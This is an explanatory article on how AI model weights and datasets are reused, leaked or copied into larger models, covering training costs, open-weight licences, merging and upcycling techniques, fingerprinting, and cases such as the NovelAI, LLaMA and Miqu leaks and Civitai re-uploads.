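# AI model weights and datasets taken without permission to train larger models

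## What weights and datasets are, and what counts as taking them

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators consists mostly of numbers called weights, which together determine how it behaves. A training program adjusts the weights a little at a time using a dataset, which is a large collection of text, images or worked examples. Large companies spend many millions of dollars training models. Universities, volunteer groups, start-ups and hobbyists train them with far less money, and many publish what they make. Some of these small developers say that larger ones have put their weights, their datasets or their models' abilities into bigger models without asking or giving credit. Some complaints concern theft in the ordinary sense. Others concern use that the developer's own licence allowed, and sometimes it is doubtful that anyone copied anything.

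### What a trained model consists of

To run a model, a person needs its weights, its architecture (the fixed plan for combining the numbers) and computing hardware. The weights are the expensive part. RAND (2024), in a study of how AI companies could guard them, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A copier might also be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Someone who has the weights therefore needs little else to run the model.

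The file is also portable. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such releases, gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight. A file that size fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A typical hobbyist's model is at least a hundred times smaller.

Copying a model's weights leaves the owner's file in place, and SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can do it without anyone noticing. A competitor can then sell access to the copy or fine-tune it (train it further on a comparatively small dataset). *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in service, describes the marginal cost of doing so as negligible. The security chief of the AI company Anthropic told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting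 that one file". Few small developers have a security chief, and when they publish their weights, nobody needs to break in to copy them.

Weights are at least stored in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with techniques and design know-how, which exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads and can leave a company through a conversation.

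### What a dataset costs

The cost of a dataset depends on whose work one counts. Most of the text in large datasets comes from the public web, and the companies that scrape it pay its writers nothing. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the same amount of text from scratch. They assumed that people would write 30 words a minute, with no time for thought or research, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Across 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much.

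The estimate deliberately assumes low wages. The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million. But the estimate covers the labour of the original writers, not the labour of the person who chose the sources, removed the duplicates and junk, and put the rest into a usable form. A small developer's complaint about a dataset is usually about this later work. The writers may have their own complaint, sometimes against the same developer.

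Data made to order has a clearer price. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022), a study of training data written by a language model, put the cost of a human-made example at $0.50 to $1.00 and a model-generated one at $0.01 to $0.02. At those rates, 50,000 examples cost at least $25,000 when people write them and at most $1,000 when a model does, which largely explains why developers train on other models' answers. Replicas of websites, on which a model practices tasks such as ordering food, are at the expensive end. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that these often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

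A company can copy a dataset as easily as any other file. After training a model on it, the company can delete its copy, and the model will still work.

### The four things someone can take

| What someone takes | Access required |
|---|---|
| Weights | The file itself: a download if the developer published it, otherwise a leak, a break-in or help from an insider |
| A dataset | A download or a scrape if it is public, otherwise the same routes as for private weights |
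| A model's outputs | An ordinary user account, or a copy of the model to run privately |
| What users type into a hosted model | Control of the servers that run the model, which normally only the host has |

Outputs matter because of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. This can give the new model some of the original's abilities without its developer having access to the original's weights. Outputs are easy to obtain, though the number taken may be large. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* reported Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run tens of millions of exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic alleged that this broke its terms of service, but not that it was definitively illegal.

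With user inputs, the operator of the service is the one who could take data. A developer who pastes unpublished code or a few hundred rows of a private dataset into a chatbot sends them to another company's computers. The terms of service determine what the company may do with them, and these can differ between versions of the same product. According to a reply on Google's developer forum, *GEMMA API. Important question*, Google may use prompts from the free tier of its AI Studio service to improve its products, but does not train on data from the paid tier. Running a downloaded model on one's own computer avoids the problem. Meta states in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for Llama models that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a copy running on someone else's machine.

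### Two pathways

Material from small developers reaches larger models through two pathways, hobbyist and corporate. In the hobbyist pathway, individuals and volunteers leak weights, scrape text and images, merge models (combine the weights of several by arithmetic) and upload the results, often to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. They usually don't make a product. In the corporate pathway, firms build products on what others made, as the software company Cursor did with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A source model is the model that the weights or outputs came from. A derived model is one whose weights started from those of a source model.

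The pathways overlap when a company trains on data that a hobbyist collected. The best-known example is Books3, a volunteer's collection of pirated books that companies later used as training data. Responsibility is hard to assign in such cases because one person did the copying and someone else got most of the benefit. The hobbyist may be both a taker and an injured party.

### Four categories

People use the word "stolen" for situations that have little in common. Four categories keep them apart, and the example under each is invented.

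- Breach of secrecy: someone obtains material that its owner kept private. *A contractor copies a start-up's unreleased speech model onto a memory stick and posts it on a file-sharing site.*
- Breach of a licence or contract: the material was available on conditions, and the user broke them. *A company downloads a translation model whose licence forbids commercial use and sells subscriptions to it.*
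- Undisclosed reuse: the licence or contract allows the use, and the user keeps quiet about it. *A firm fine-tunes a student's freely licensed model, runs it on its own servers and presents it as in-house work.*
- Similarity that arose independently: neither party took anything from the other. *Two laboratories train on the same public encyclopaedia, and both chatbots give the same wrong date for a battle.*

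The first question in any dispute is whether anything passed between the two parties. Resemblance between their models is weak evidence of that, because both may descend from the same third model or have learned from its outputs. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, describe this as a problem of hidden heritage, in which developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard form, so outsiders cannot tell where a model's behavior came from.

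If weights or data did pass from one party to another, it matters whether the owner had kept them private. Using a model that its developer has already put up for download doesn't breach secrecy, but it may breach the licence. For example, a company that doesn't name its source model would breach a licence that requires credit. Without that requirement, the same reuse may be undisclosed but not a breach.

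The categories overlap. The contractor with the memory stick, for example, has presumably broken an employment contract as well as taken a secret. Scraped text with no licence is harder to classify because there are no terms to break. It is closest to the second category, since the user acts without the permission that copyright may require, but much of the current litigation is about whether training on such text does require permission.

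### What open-weight licences permit and require

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though the licence may set conditions. People often loosely call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places releases on a spectrum from fully closed to fully open, with most public releases somewhere in between. In a fully open release, the developer gives away the weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is near the open end. It publishes its weights and training code under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and its fine-tuning data as a single dataset in which each component keeps its original licence. Anyone who uses the dataset must therefore comply with several licences.

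Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, which let anyone use, modify and sell the model, including inside a closed product, as long as redistributed copies keep the licence text and copyright notices. Chae and colleagues found that 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT. Another 15 per cent had no explicit licence.

In practice, credit is often lost even where a licence requires it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced permissively licensed datasets to the models trained on them, and those models to applications. Only 27.59 per cent of models kept the notices of a properly documented dataset, and only 5.75 per cent of applications kept those of a properly documented model. The audit covered licence, notice and readme files, so it would have missed credit given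 elsewhere, such as on a company's website. Much of the loss is probably carelessness, and it often begins with the original developer, since 95.8 per cent of the permissively labelled models did not include the licence text that others were supposed to pass on.

Other developers write their own terms. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), a comparison of such licences, lists limits on the number of users, approval requirements for commercial use, and bans on training new models with the outputs. Llama 2's licence had two of these restrictions. Fortune (2023) reported at its release that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence from Meta, and that nobody could use the model to improve other large language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta replaced the ban with a requirement to give credit. A developer who trains a model on Llama's outputs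 and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama". A product built on Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama", and Meta does not consider a footnote on the last page of a four-page article prominent enough.

Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma is a derivative of Gemma, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights. Google (2026), in *Gemma 4*, then moved the next generation to the Apache 2.0 license.

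Moonshot AI has instead added restrictions to its licences. Its 2025 Kimi K2 licence added one condition to the MIT text, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show the model's name on screen. The licence for *Kimi-K3* keeps that rule and adds a second one for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, it needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. The licence does not ban training competing models. It also exempts purely internal use from both conditions, so a large firm could run K3 for its own staff without displaying the model's name.

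### Why a small developer sees so little

Moonshot AI gives up little in practice with that exemption, because it could hardly have checked. Once a file is on another company's servers, whoever released it can't see it, whether that is Meta or a student. Chae and colleagues observe that open-weight developers, unlike companies that host their own models, often have no practical way to monitor what others build. A company that hosts its model at least has a record of accounts and requests.

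Larger firms don't volunteer much either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training data and computing power were among the topics on which the companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) notes that the team raised the standard for several indicators that year. Companies that release their weights can still score low, as Alibaba did with 26 and DeepSeek with 32. Much fuller disclosure is evidently possible, since IBM scored 95.

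Epoch AI, a research group, found that even start-ups selling training environments to the large laboratories do not always know how the laboratories use them. One founder could not say whether customers used the product to record model solutions as training examples or to let a model practise by trial and error. Someone who publishes a dataset on Hugging Face knows even less, because they see only a download count and have no customers to ask.

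## How a small model's weights become part of a larger model

Engineers with a copy of a model's weights can build them into another model in five main ways. Further training and merging leave the number of weights unchanged, while adding layers, upcycling and grafting produce a bigger model. All five methods work the same way whether or not the engineers have permission to use the weights. Most documented examples involve companies that reused their own models or openly licensed ones, because people rarely publish the technical details of a theft.

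### Training the same model further

Training normally begins with random weights. An engineer can instead begin with the weights of a source model, without knowing what data it was trained on. If the new dataset is large and general, this is called continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Either way, the derived model starts as an exact copy of the source, and its weights then diverge from the source's as training continues.

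Starting from trained weights instead of random ones can save a lot of compute (the amount of calculation). *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) measured this saving with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model whose developers also published snapshots from partway through its training. The task was a series of reasoning exercises in stages of increasing difficulty. Starting from a snapshot taken after only about 2 billion tokens of training, the model completed stage 8 with about an eighth of the compute it needed from random weights. A snapshot taken after about 210 billion tokens completed stage 24 with about a ninth of the compute the earlier snapshot needed.

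Those figures cover one narrow skill and leave out the compute used to train the snapshots. Anyone who reuses a published model doesn't have to repeat that training. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training the later snapshot took roughly three times the entire compute budget of the run that started from it.

The source model can still be detected in a model built from its weights. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) studied the attention blocks, the parts of a language model that relate each token to the others. They measured how widely the attention weights in each layer spread around their average, which gave a curve from the first layer to the last. The curve for Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct was virtually identical to that for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the model Nvidia had openly fine-tuned to make it.

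### Merging

Merging needs no training at all. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took models that shared a base, meaning that all of them were fine-tuned versions of the same source model. They subtracted the base's weights from each model's weights, which left a list of the changes that fine-tuning had made. They then added the changes back to the base, multiplied by a strength λ. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form, with a separate λ for each model:

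new = base + Σ λᵢ (modelᵢ − base)

Suppose a model had only three weights, and the base was (4, 2, 5). One hobbyist fine-tunes it on recipes and gets (6, 2, 4). Another fine-tunes it on legal questions and gets (4, 6, 6). The changes are (2, 0, −1) and (0, 4, 1). With λ set to ½ for both, the scaled changes add up to (1, 2, 0), and the merged model is (5, 4, 5), which here is the average of the two fine-tuned models. The changes to the third weight cancelled out, so the merged model loses whatever each hobbyist's training had achieved there.

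Merged models lose little of the original models' accuracy. When Ilharco's team combined pairs of specialist image classifiers, the merged models kept 98.9 per cent of the specialists' accuracy on average. The best merge of all eight classifiers kept 91.2 per cent. The team also searched Hugging Face for public checkpoints (saved sets of weights) compatible with its own text models, and found 427. Adding the most helpful checkpoint for each of four tasks raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain was small, but the team needed only the files from the checkpoints' developers.

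The formula needs models with the same number of weights in the same arrangement, but that isn't enough. The units inside a layer can be in any order without affecting what the network computes, so two models that started from different random weights will usually have the same skill in different places. Averaging them is like averaging two spreadsheets whose columns are in different orders. Fine-tuning from a shared base keeps the units in the same order. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a fuller explanation: adding two sets of changes to a base gives the model internal features that are roughly the sum of the features each set produces alone.

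A merged model stays close to its base, so the base is usually easy to recognise. The individual contributions are harder to pick out but may still be detectable. Ilharco and colleagues found that the changes from different tasks are nearly orthogonal, meaning they point in almost unrelated directions. A strong overlap between a hobbyist's changes and those in someone else's model would therefore need explaining. One innocent explanation is that both people trained for similar tasks. The largest overlaps in the study were between similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition.

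### Adding depth

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer's output has the same format as its input. An engineer can therefore make a taller stack by repeating layers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, describe how the South Korean company Upstage did this with Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model from the French company Mistral AI. They call the method depth up-scaling:

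1. Make two copies of the 32-layer model.
2. Remove the last 8 layers from one copy and the first 8 from the other.
3. Join the two 24-layer pieces into a 48-layer model.
4. Continue pretraining until the joined model works well.

The cuts make the join less abrupt. If Upstage had stacked two whole copies, layer 32, which prepares the final output, would have fed into layer 1, which normally receives text that the model has barely processed. With the cuts, layer 24 feeds into layer 9. The stack still performed worse than Mistral 7B at first, but it recovered quickly with further training. The finished base model averaged 66.04 on six benchmarks, compared with 60.97 for Mistral 7B.

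Upstage had permission to use Mistral 7B's weights, which Mistral AI had released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Upstage disclosed the reuse in its paper, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* (2026) entry also lists Mistral 7B as SOLAR's base. The same four steps would work as well on leaked weights.

Hobbyists can also do this. Kim and colleagues note that someone in the open-model community had independently built a stack in the same way, and link to the Hugging Face page of a user called Undi95. *XMainframe* (2024), a model for modernising old mainframe software, was later built from DeepSeek-Coder 7B using the same method. Its developers removed 6 layers from each of two 30-layer copies and joined the rest into a model with 48 layers and 10.5 billion weights.

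Companies do the same with their own small models. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Meituan trained a half-size model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked copies of it to form the starting weights of the full 28-layer model. In its experiments, the error rate of models started this way rose at first, then fell faster than that of randomly initialised models and ended lower.

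The repeated layers in a model like SOLAR are a trace of the smaller model. SOLAR's layers 9 and 25, for example, both began as Mistral's layer 9. The join between the two copies may also be visible in the size of the weights. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Sunk Costs* that the typical size of the weights in well-trained models tends to grow from the early layers to the late ones. When they stacked two copies of a 20-layer model, the size fell at the join by about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. After 16,000 more training steps, about four-fifths of that drop had disappeared. Repeating each layer immediately after itself gave better results with well-trained models and left no sudden drop. The lack of a drop is therefore no evidence that someone trained a model from scratch.

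### Upcycling into a mixture of experts

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, a layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more weights without proportionately more computation per token. A model without this arrangement is called dense.

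Upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, follow the standard recipe. They copy the feed-forward block once for each expert, copy everything else once, and give the router random weights. Suppose that the attention block costs 1 unit and the feed-forward block 2, and that the new model has eight experts and uses two for each token:

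| | Attention | Feed-forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Upcycled layer, weights stored | 1 | 16 | 17, plus the router |
| Upcycled layer, weights used per token | 1 | 4 | 5, plus the router |

The layer is now more than five times as large but uses less than twice the computation per token. The exact growth depends on the architecture. In Liew's models, the feed-forward block is three times the size of the attention block, so eight copies of the feed-forward block would make a layer 6.25 times as large.

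At this point all the experts are identical, so the larger model gives the same answers as the original whichever ones the router picks. The benefit comes from further training, in which the experts are supposed to specialise. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which describes a family of multilingual models made by upcycling, explains that exact copies don't specialise easily because there are no initial differences between them for training to build on. Developers therefore often add some randomness to the copies.

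One well-documented example is Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba's Qwen team built in 2024 from its own Qwen-1.8B, the source model named on the download page. The team divided the feed-forward block into segments to make 64 smaller experts and added some randomness. Four experts are always active, and the router picks another four from the remaining 60. The resulting model has 14.3 billion weights and uses 2.7 billion per token. It scored about as well as the dense Qwen1.5-7B, and Qwen reported that it cost 75 per cent less to train. Reuse doesn't explain all of that saving, because a mixture of experts that uses so few weights per token costs less to train anyway.

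Qwen1.5-MoE is a useful test case because it is known to descend from Qwen-1.8B. Yoon and colleagues found that the two models' attention curves remained strongly similar despite the change of architecture. In the same paper, they allege that Huawei upcycled its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a claim that is disputed.

Attention weights are a sensible place to look for copying, because upcycling may rearrange the feed-forward weights beyond easy recognition. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) started from Alibaba's video model Wan2.2 5B and copied its attention weights directly into a model that handles several media. The original feed-forward blocks had 14,336 units each, and each of the 128 new experts received its own random selection of 1,024. A position-by-position comparison of the feed-forward blocks would show almost no match, even though the random selection would leave out, on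 average, only about one of the original units in each layer.

Developers can also combine several small models into one large one. *SPRI* (2026), a paper on upcycling with limited data, describes an earlier method called BTX, which involves training separate dense models on different subjects, turning each model's feed-forward blocks into experts, and averaging the remaining weights. Basic upcycling no longer requires custom software. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists it as a built-in feature of Nvidia's training library, which can split and duplicate a model's feed-forward blocks so that the new model's output initially matches the old one's.

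### Grafting a ready-made part

Sometimes a developer wants only one component of a model. The usual example is an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. A language model can't use those lists directly, so the developer trains a small connector to convert them to the right format. If the encoder produces lists of 1,024 numbers and the language model takes lists of 4,096, the simplest connector is a grid of about 4.2 million weights, compared with billions in the language model.

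If the developer freezes the encoder's weights while training the rest of the model, those weights stay identical to the original, and anyone with both files can confirm the match. If the developer trains the encoder too, the match becomes approximate, as with fine-tuning. The South Korean company Naver drew criticism for using an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen in one of its own models.

A larger model can also reuse only scattered parts of a smaller one. In January 2026 the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) said that Upstage expected to enlarge its 102-billion-weight model to about 200 billion weights by depth up-scaling. Upstage instead built *Solar Open 2*, which has 250 billion weights but the same number of layers, most of which use a different kind of attention. Upstage carried over only 2.3 per cent of the weights and set the rest at random. It reports that the transfer improved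 the starting point and sped up early training.

Here both models belong to the same company. If a company did this with someone else's model, more than 97 per cent of the new weights would have no connection to the source, and a comparison of the two models as a whole could easily miss the weights that did. Upstage now requires anyone who uses Solar Open 2 to make another model, including by distillation, to begin the new model's name with "Solar" and display "Built with Solar".

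### How much reuse saves, and when it stops paying

How much compute it saves to grow a larger model from a smaller one depends heavily on whether one counts the compute used to train the smaller model. Wang and colleagues trained a 17-billion-weight mixture of experts, doubled its layers, trained it further, and then doubled its experts to reach 70 billion weights, using a trillion tokens in all. The final model averaged 64.2 on a set of benchmarks, while a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute averaged 58.0, a relative gain of 10.6 per cent for the grown model. In smaller experiments that also counted the compute used to train the original, the grown models were mostly about as good as those trained from scratch, or slightly better.

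A company that plans to grow its own model has to count the compute for all of its training, but someone who takes another developer's checkpoint pays only for the additional compute. The taker also gains more if the checkpoint has had more training. Wang's team enlarged a 3-billion-weight model to 6 billion weights at various points in its training and gave each enlarged version the same amount of extra compute. Average accuracy reached 42.1 per cent from an early checkpoint and 49.0 per cent from a late one, compared with 38.8 per cent from random weights.

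In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) studied the case where someone has only a published checkpoint and wants a wider model. Doubling the number of weights gave the most reliable gains. Beyond a certain growth factor, starting from scratch worked just as well. The advantage also shrank with longer training, and was clearest at or below 20 tokens per weight. Companies often train on far more tokens per weight than that. The first Solar Open had nearly 200.

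The largest model in Mallik's experiments had only 1.2 billion weights, so the exact limits may not carry over to bigger models. If the general pattern holds, a hobbyist's 7-billion-weight model could be a good starting point for a 14-billion-weight model but of very little use for one with a trillion.

The evidence on upcycling is more divided. Liew and colleagues calculated when a model trained from scratch would catch up with an upcycled one if it received as much text as the upcycled model did after copying. For eight experts copied from a 1-billion-weight model, the answer was about 4 billion tokens, and the threshold fell as the original got larger. The calculation assumes that the original had trained on an equally large amount of text. This is discouraging for anyone planning a long run, because the head start disappears even when the comparison leaves out the computation used to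 train the original. It probably disappears because well-trained copies are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for them to specialise. Liew's team also found that, without an existing dense model, it is better to train the desired model directly than to make a dense one first.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models in full, also trains from scratch. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) explain that the head start from upcycling did not last over a longer run in an earlier study of the institute's OLMoE model. *Drop-Upcycling* also reports that plain upcycling eventually falls behind, but proposes resetting part of each copied expert to random values to fix this. Models built this way kept their lead over mixture-of-experts models built by other methods in runs of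 hundreds of billions of tokens.

Upcycling also works poorly in very short training runs. *SPRI* found that without large-scale pretraining data, the earlier upcycling methods it tested did worse than fine-tuning the dense model. Upcycling someone else's model therefore looks most attractive to a mid-sized developer with enough data to make the experts specialise but not enough money to train a model from scratch. A hobbyist would usually do better to fine-tune, and the largest laboratories have the least to gain from a small developer's weights.

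## How hobbyists leak, merge and re-upload model weights

Hobbyists can fine-tune or merge models on cheap hardware, but they need someone else's weights to start from. Some developers publish their weights, and others keep theirs private until somebody leaks them. People copy the weights to their own accounts, merge them with other models and upload the results under new names. Others then merge those models again. After a few rounds, even the person who made a model may not know what went into it.

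### NovelAI's image model, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service for AI-written stories and AI-drawn pictures. Its owner, Anlatan, trained the service's anime model from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image model, and kept the new weights private. The weights appeared online in October 2022. Analytics India Magazine reported that a user of the anonymous message board 4chan had obtained the model through an exploit on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Anyone could then make the images that NovelAI had reserved for paying users.

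NovelAI also accused AUTOMATIC1111, the developer of a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion, of stealing its code. The magazine sided with the developer and reported that the disputed code was open source and older than NovelAI's. The leak of the weights is much less doubtful, because Anlatan confirmed it in takedown notices. On 12 November it complained to Google about two online notebooks that people were using to distribute the leaked files. Later that month Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a project and 23 copies of it made by other users. According to Anlatan, the project contained some of its server code and linked to downloads of its leaked software, and this was the second time it had caught the same user. Deleting the project would make the weights harder to find but would not remove the files.

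Some uploaders also attached new licence terms to their copies. In *ModelBackup*, SurpassHR uploaded a 4.27-gigabyte file to Hugging Face with the note "NovelAI Leak" and a tag for the GPL, a free-software licence that permits commercial use. Anlatan had told GitHub that its work was not under any open-source licence.

The notices were about copies of Anlatan's own files. The claim that popular community merges contain the leaked weights comes from users, many of them anonymous. In a Hugging Face thread titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), someone posted the text of the notices sent to Google as evidence against the model Anything V3. Others replied that Anlatan had sent no notice about that model. One asked if NovelAI hadn't itself taken artists' work for training.

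The account githubLEAKnovelai made a more specific accusation against OrangeMixs, another family of merges. It alleged that the merge recipe included a file called animefull-final-pruned, which it identified as the leaked model. A recipe written by the maker would be good evidence, better than a resemblance between pictures. But Anlatan has not publicly confirmed the accusation. The maker of OrangeMixs closed a similar complaint from ryuuusyutumodelleaked, in *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, without a visible answer.

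Hobbyists who merge models may not know whether the result contains leaked weights. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a Hugging Face user wanted to avoid fine-tuning the leaked weights by accident. The model's maker replied that the leak was not the base but could have come in with one of the merged models, and added, "I forgot which models I merged it with." The maker promised to use only Waifu Diffusion, an openly released anime model, for the next version, but said remaking the current one would cost too much.

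### Why repeated merging hides a model's origin

NovelAI's leaked model was easy to merge because many hobbyist models were also based on Stable Diffusion. Averaging it with one of them produces a model that keeps the fine-tuning changes from each at half strength. If someone then averages that model with a third, and the result with a fourth, NovelAI's share falls to a quarter and then an eighth.

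With each round of merging, the number of possible ancestors grows and each one's share shrinks. If every merge combines two models, three rounds can bring together eight original models, and five rounds can bring together 32. The merged file contains only the final weights, so a full list of ancestors exists only if every maker recorded which models they used. If one person forgets, everyone who builds on that model has an incomplete record, even if they keep careful notes themselves.

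NovelAI eventually published the weights of what it calls its oldest anime model, which is probably the one that leaked. They were on Hugging Face by September 2024, when *Update README.md* (TheFresh, 2024) proposed small corrections to the model's description. NovelAI offers the model for research and personal use under two licences that apply together, one of which forbids commercial use. Hobbyists can now get the weights legitimately, but these terms still do not permit a company to sell access to a merge containing them.

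### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers, government officials and members of civil society whose applications it approved. According to *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, in Computing, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan on 3 March, about a week after applications opened. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so Meta could not stop the model's spread by having one copy removed.

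Meta did not deny the leak of its model weights when the news site Vice asked about it, as Boughedda reported for Investing.com, and a spokesperson said the company aimed to share its models with the research community. Whoever first passed the weights on had presumably received them under Meta's conditions, so the leak was closer to a breach of licence than the NovelAI leak, which began with an intrusion.

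Politicians treated Meta, a large developer, as the source of a danger. In June, US senator Hawley (2023) and a colleague wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA's possible use in fraud, malware and harassment. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and asked what Meta had done to prevent abuse. The following month Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model that most companies could use commercially, so hobbyists no longer needed a leaked copy to get a capable language model from Meta.

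### Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b, and somebody posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The model did nearly as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, on a test called EQ-Bench, and people began to guess where it had come from. According to its description, it used the same prompt format as Mistral AI's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized", and others suspected that Mistral had secretly leaked the model.

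Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The users had been right about the company and the quantisation but, on Mensch's account, wrong that the leak was deliberate. Mensch also said that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, so its weights had passed from Meta to Mistral and then to a customer before a hobbyist saw them. Meta's licence allowed the first step. The leak breached secrecy, and probably the customer's contract too.

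Mistral had given the customer a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. People still built on it. Users in *Might consider attribution*, the Hugging Face discussion that Mensch started, noted that several people had converted the file back to 16-bit numbers, a format suitable for training. Conversion does not recover the lost digits, so a weight rounded from 0.137 to 0.14 becomes 0.140. But the converted model is close enough to the original to fine-tune.

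The leaked copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise its model. A watermark can show whose copy leaked if each customer's copy has a different one. Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to delete the model and suggested only that the uploader might consider giving credit. Some users thanked him, and one asked him to release the full-precision version since "the cat is out of the bag". Another called the model stolen and angrily compared such requests to demanding a game's source code because somebody had already reverse-engineered it.

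### Complaints from creators on Civitai

Hobbyists also complain that others take their work. Many who make image models share them on Civitai, often as LoRAs, which are small files of weight changes that add a character or style to a larger model. SeaArt, a commercial image service, has its own library of models. Users uploaded most of them, and SeaArt sells plans that let people generate more images with them. Plisio's *SeaArt AI Review* says Star Cluster, a Singapore company, operates the service, and repeats the company's claim of more than 30 million monthly users.

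In *Please implement a function to prevent unauthorized import from civitai*, CB complained to SeaArt that an account imitating CB's Civitai name had re-uploaded models that CB had barred from use outside Civitai. CB had tried to establish a claim to the files by uploading them to SeaArt first, but the copies still appeared. SeaArt let creators claim their models, but CB found the procedure slow and had to repeat it each time. In *Response to unauthorized and illegal reproduction of models on seaart*, CB added that SeaArt had left CB's own attempt to import the models unanswered for more than 24 hours, while the imitator's import seemed to go through. CB suspected that SeaArt itself ran the account but gave no direct evidence, and an ordinary user could also have run it.

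Plisio, a payments company that publishes reviews on its blog, reports that in April 2025 a creator documented the copying of roughly 1,800 LoRAs from Civitai to SeaArt. The allegation is hard to assess because the review does not name the creator or say who uploaded the copies.

Creators have made the same complaint about other sites. In *Civitai models replicated on other platforms*, Adel_AI described releasing Fluxmania V5 in early access on Civitai and finding it free on the rival service Tensor.Art a few hours later. Tensor.Art removed that copy on request, but Adel_AI said that such requests usually got no response. In *Copyright infringement*, freekhitman reported that a model on Hugging Face had been taken from Civitai without its creator's permission. Some re-uploaders credit their sources. v2ray's *CivitAI Collection* links each copy to the original and explains that Hugging Face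 is more convenient because it doesn't require a login. A creator who forbids re-uploading would still object.

SeaArt's public response to CB consists of two status labels. It marked the request for a block on unauthorised imports "Completed", without explaining what it had changed, and marked the other complaint "Need Customer Service". In *Response regarding the secondary use of prompts*, its support staff told a user who was angry about copied prompts (the written instructions for making an image) that SeaArt respected creators' work but had no feature that could completely prevent copying. SeaArt's *FAQ* tells users to get the owner's authorisation before using other people's works commercially, and leaves the risk with the users.

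If CB's account is accurate, the re-uploads broke the creator's stated terms. The account does not establish that SeaArt's staff uploaded the models. SeaArt could have earned money from them either way, since it sells the computing time people use to run them.

### Why file hashes catch only exact copies

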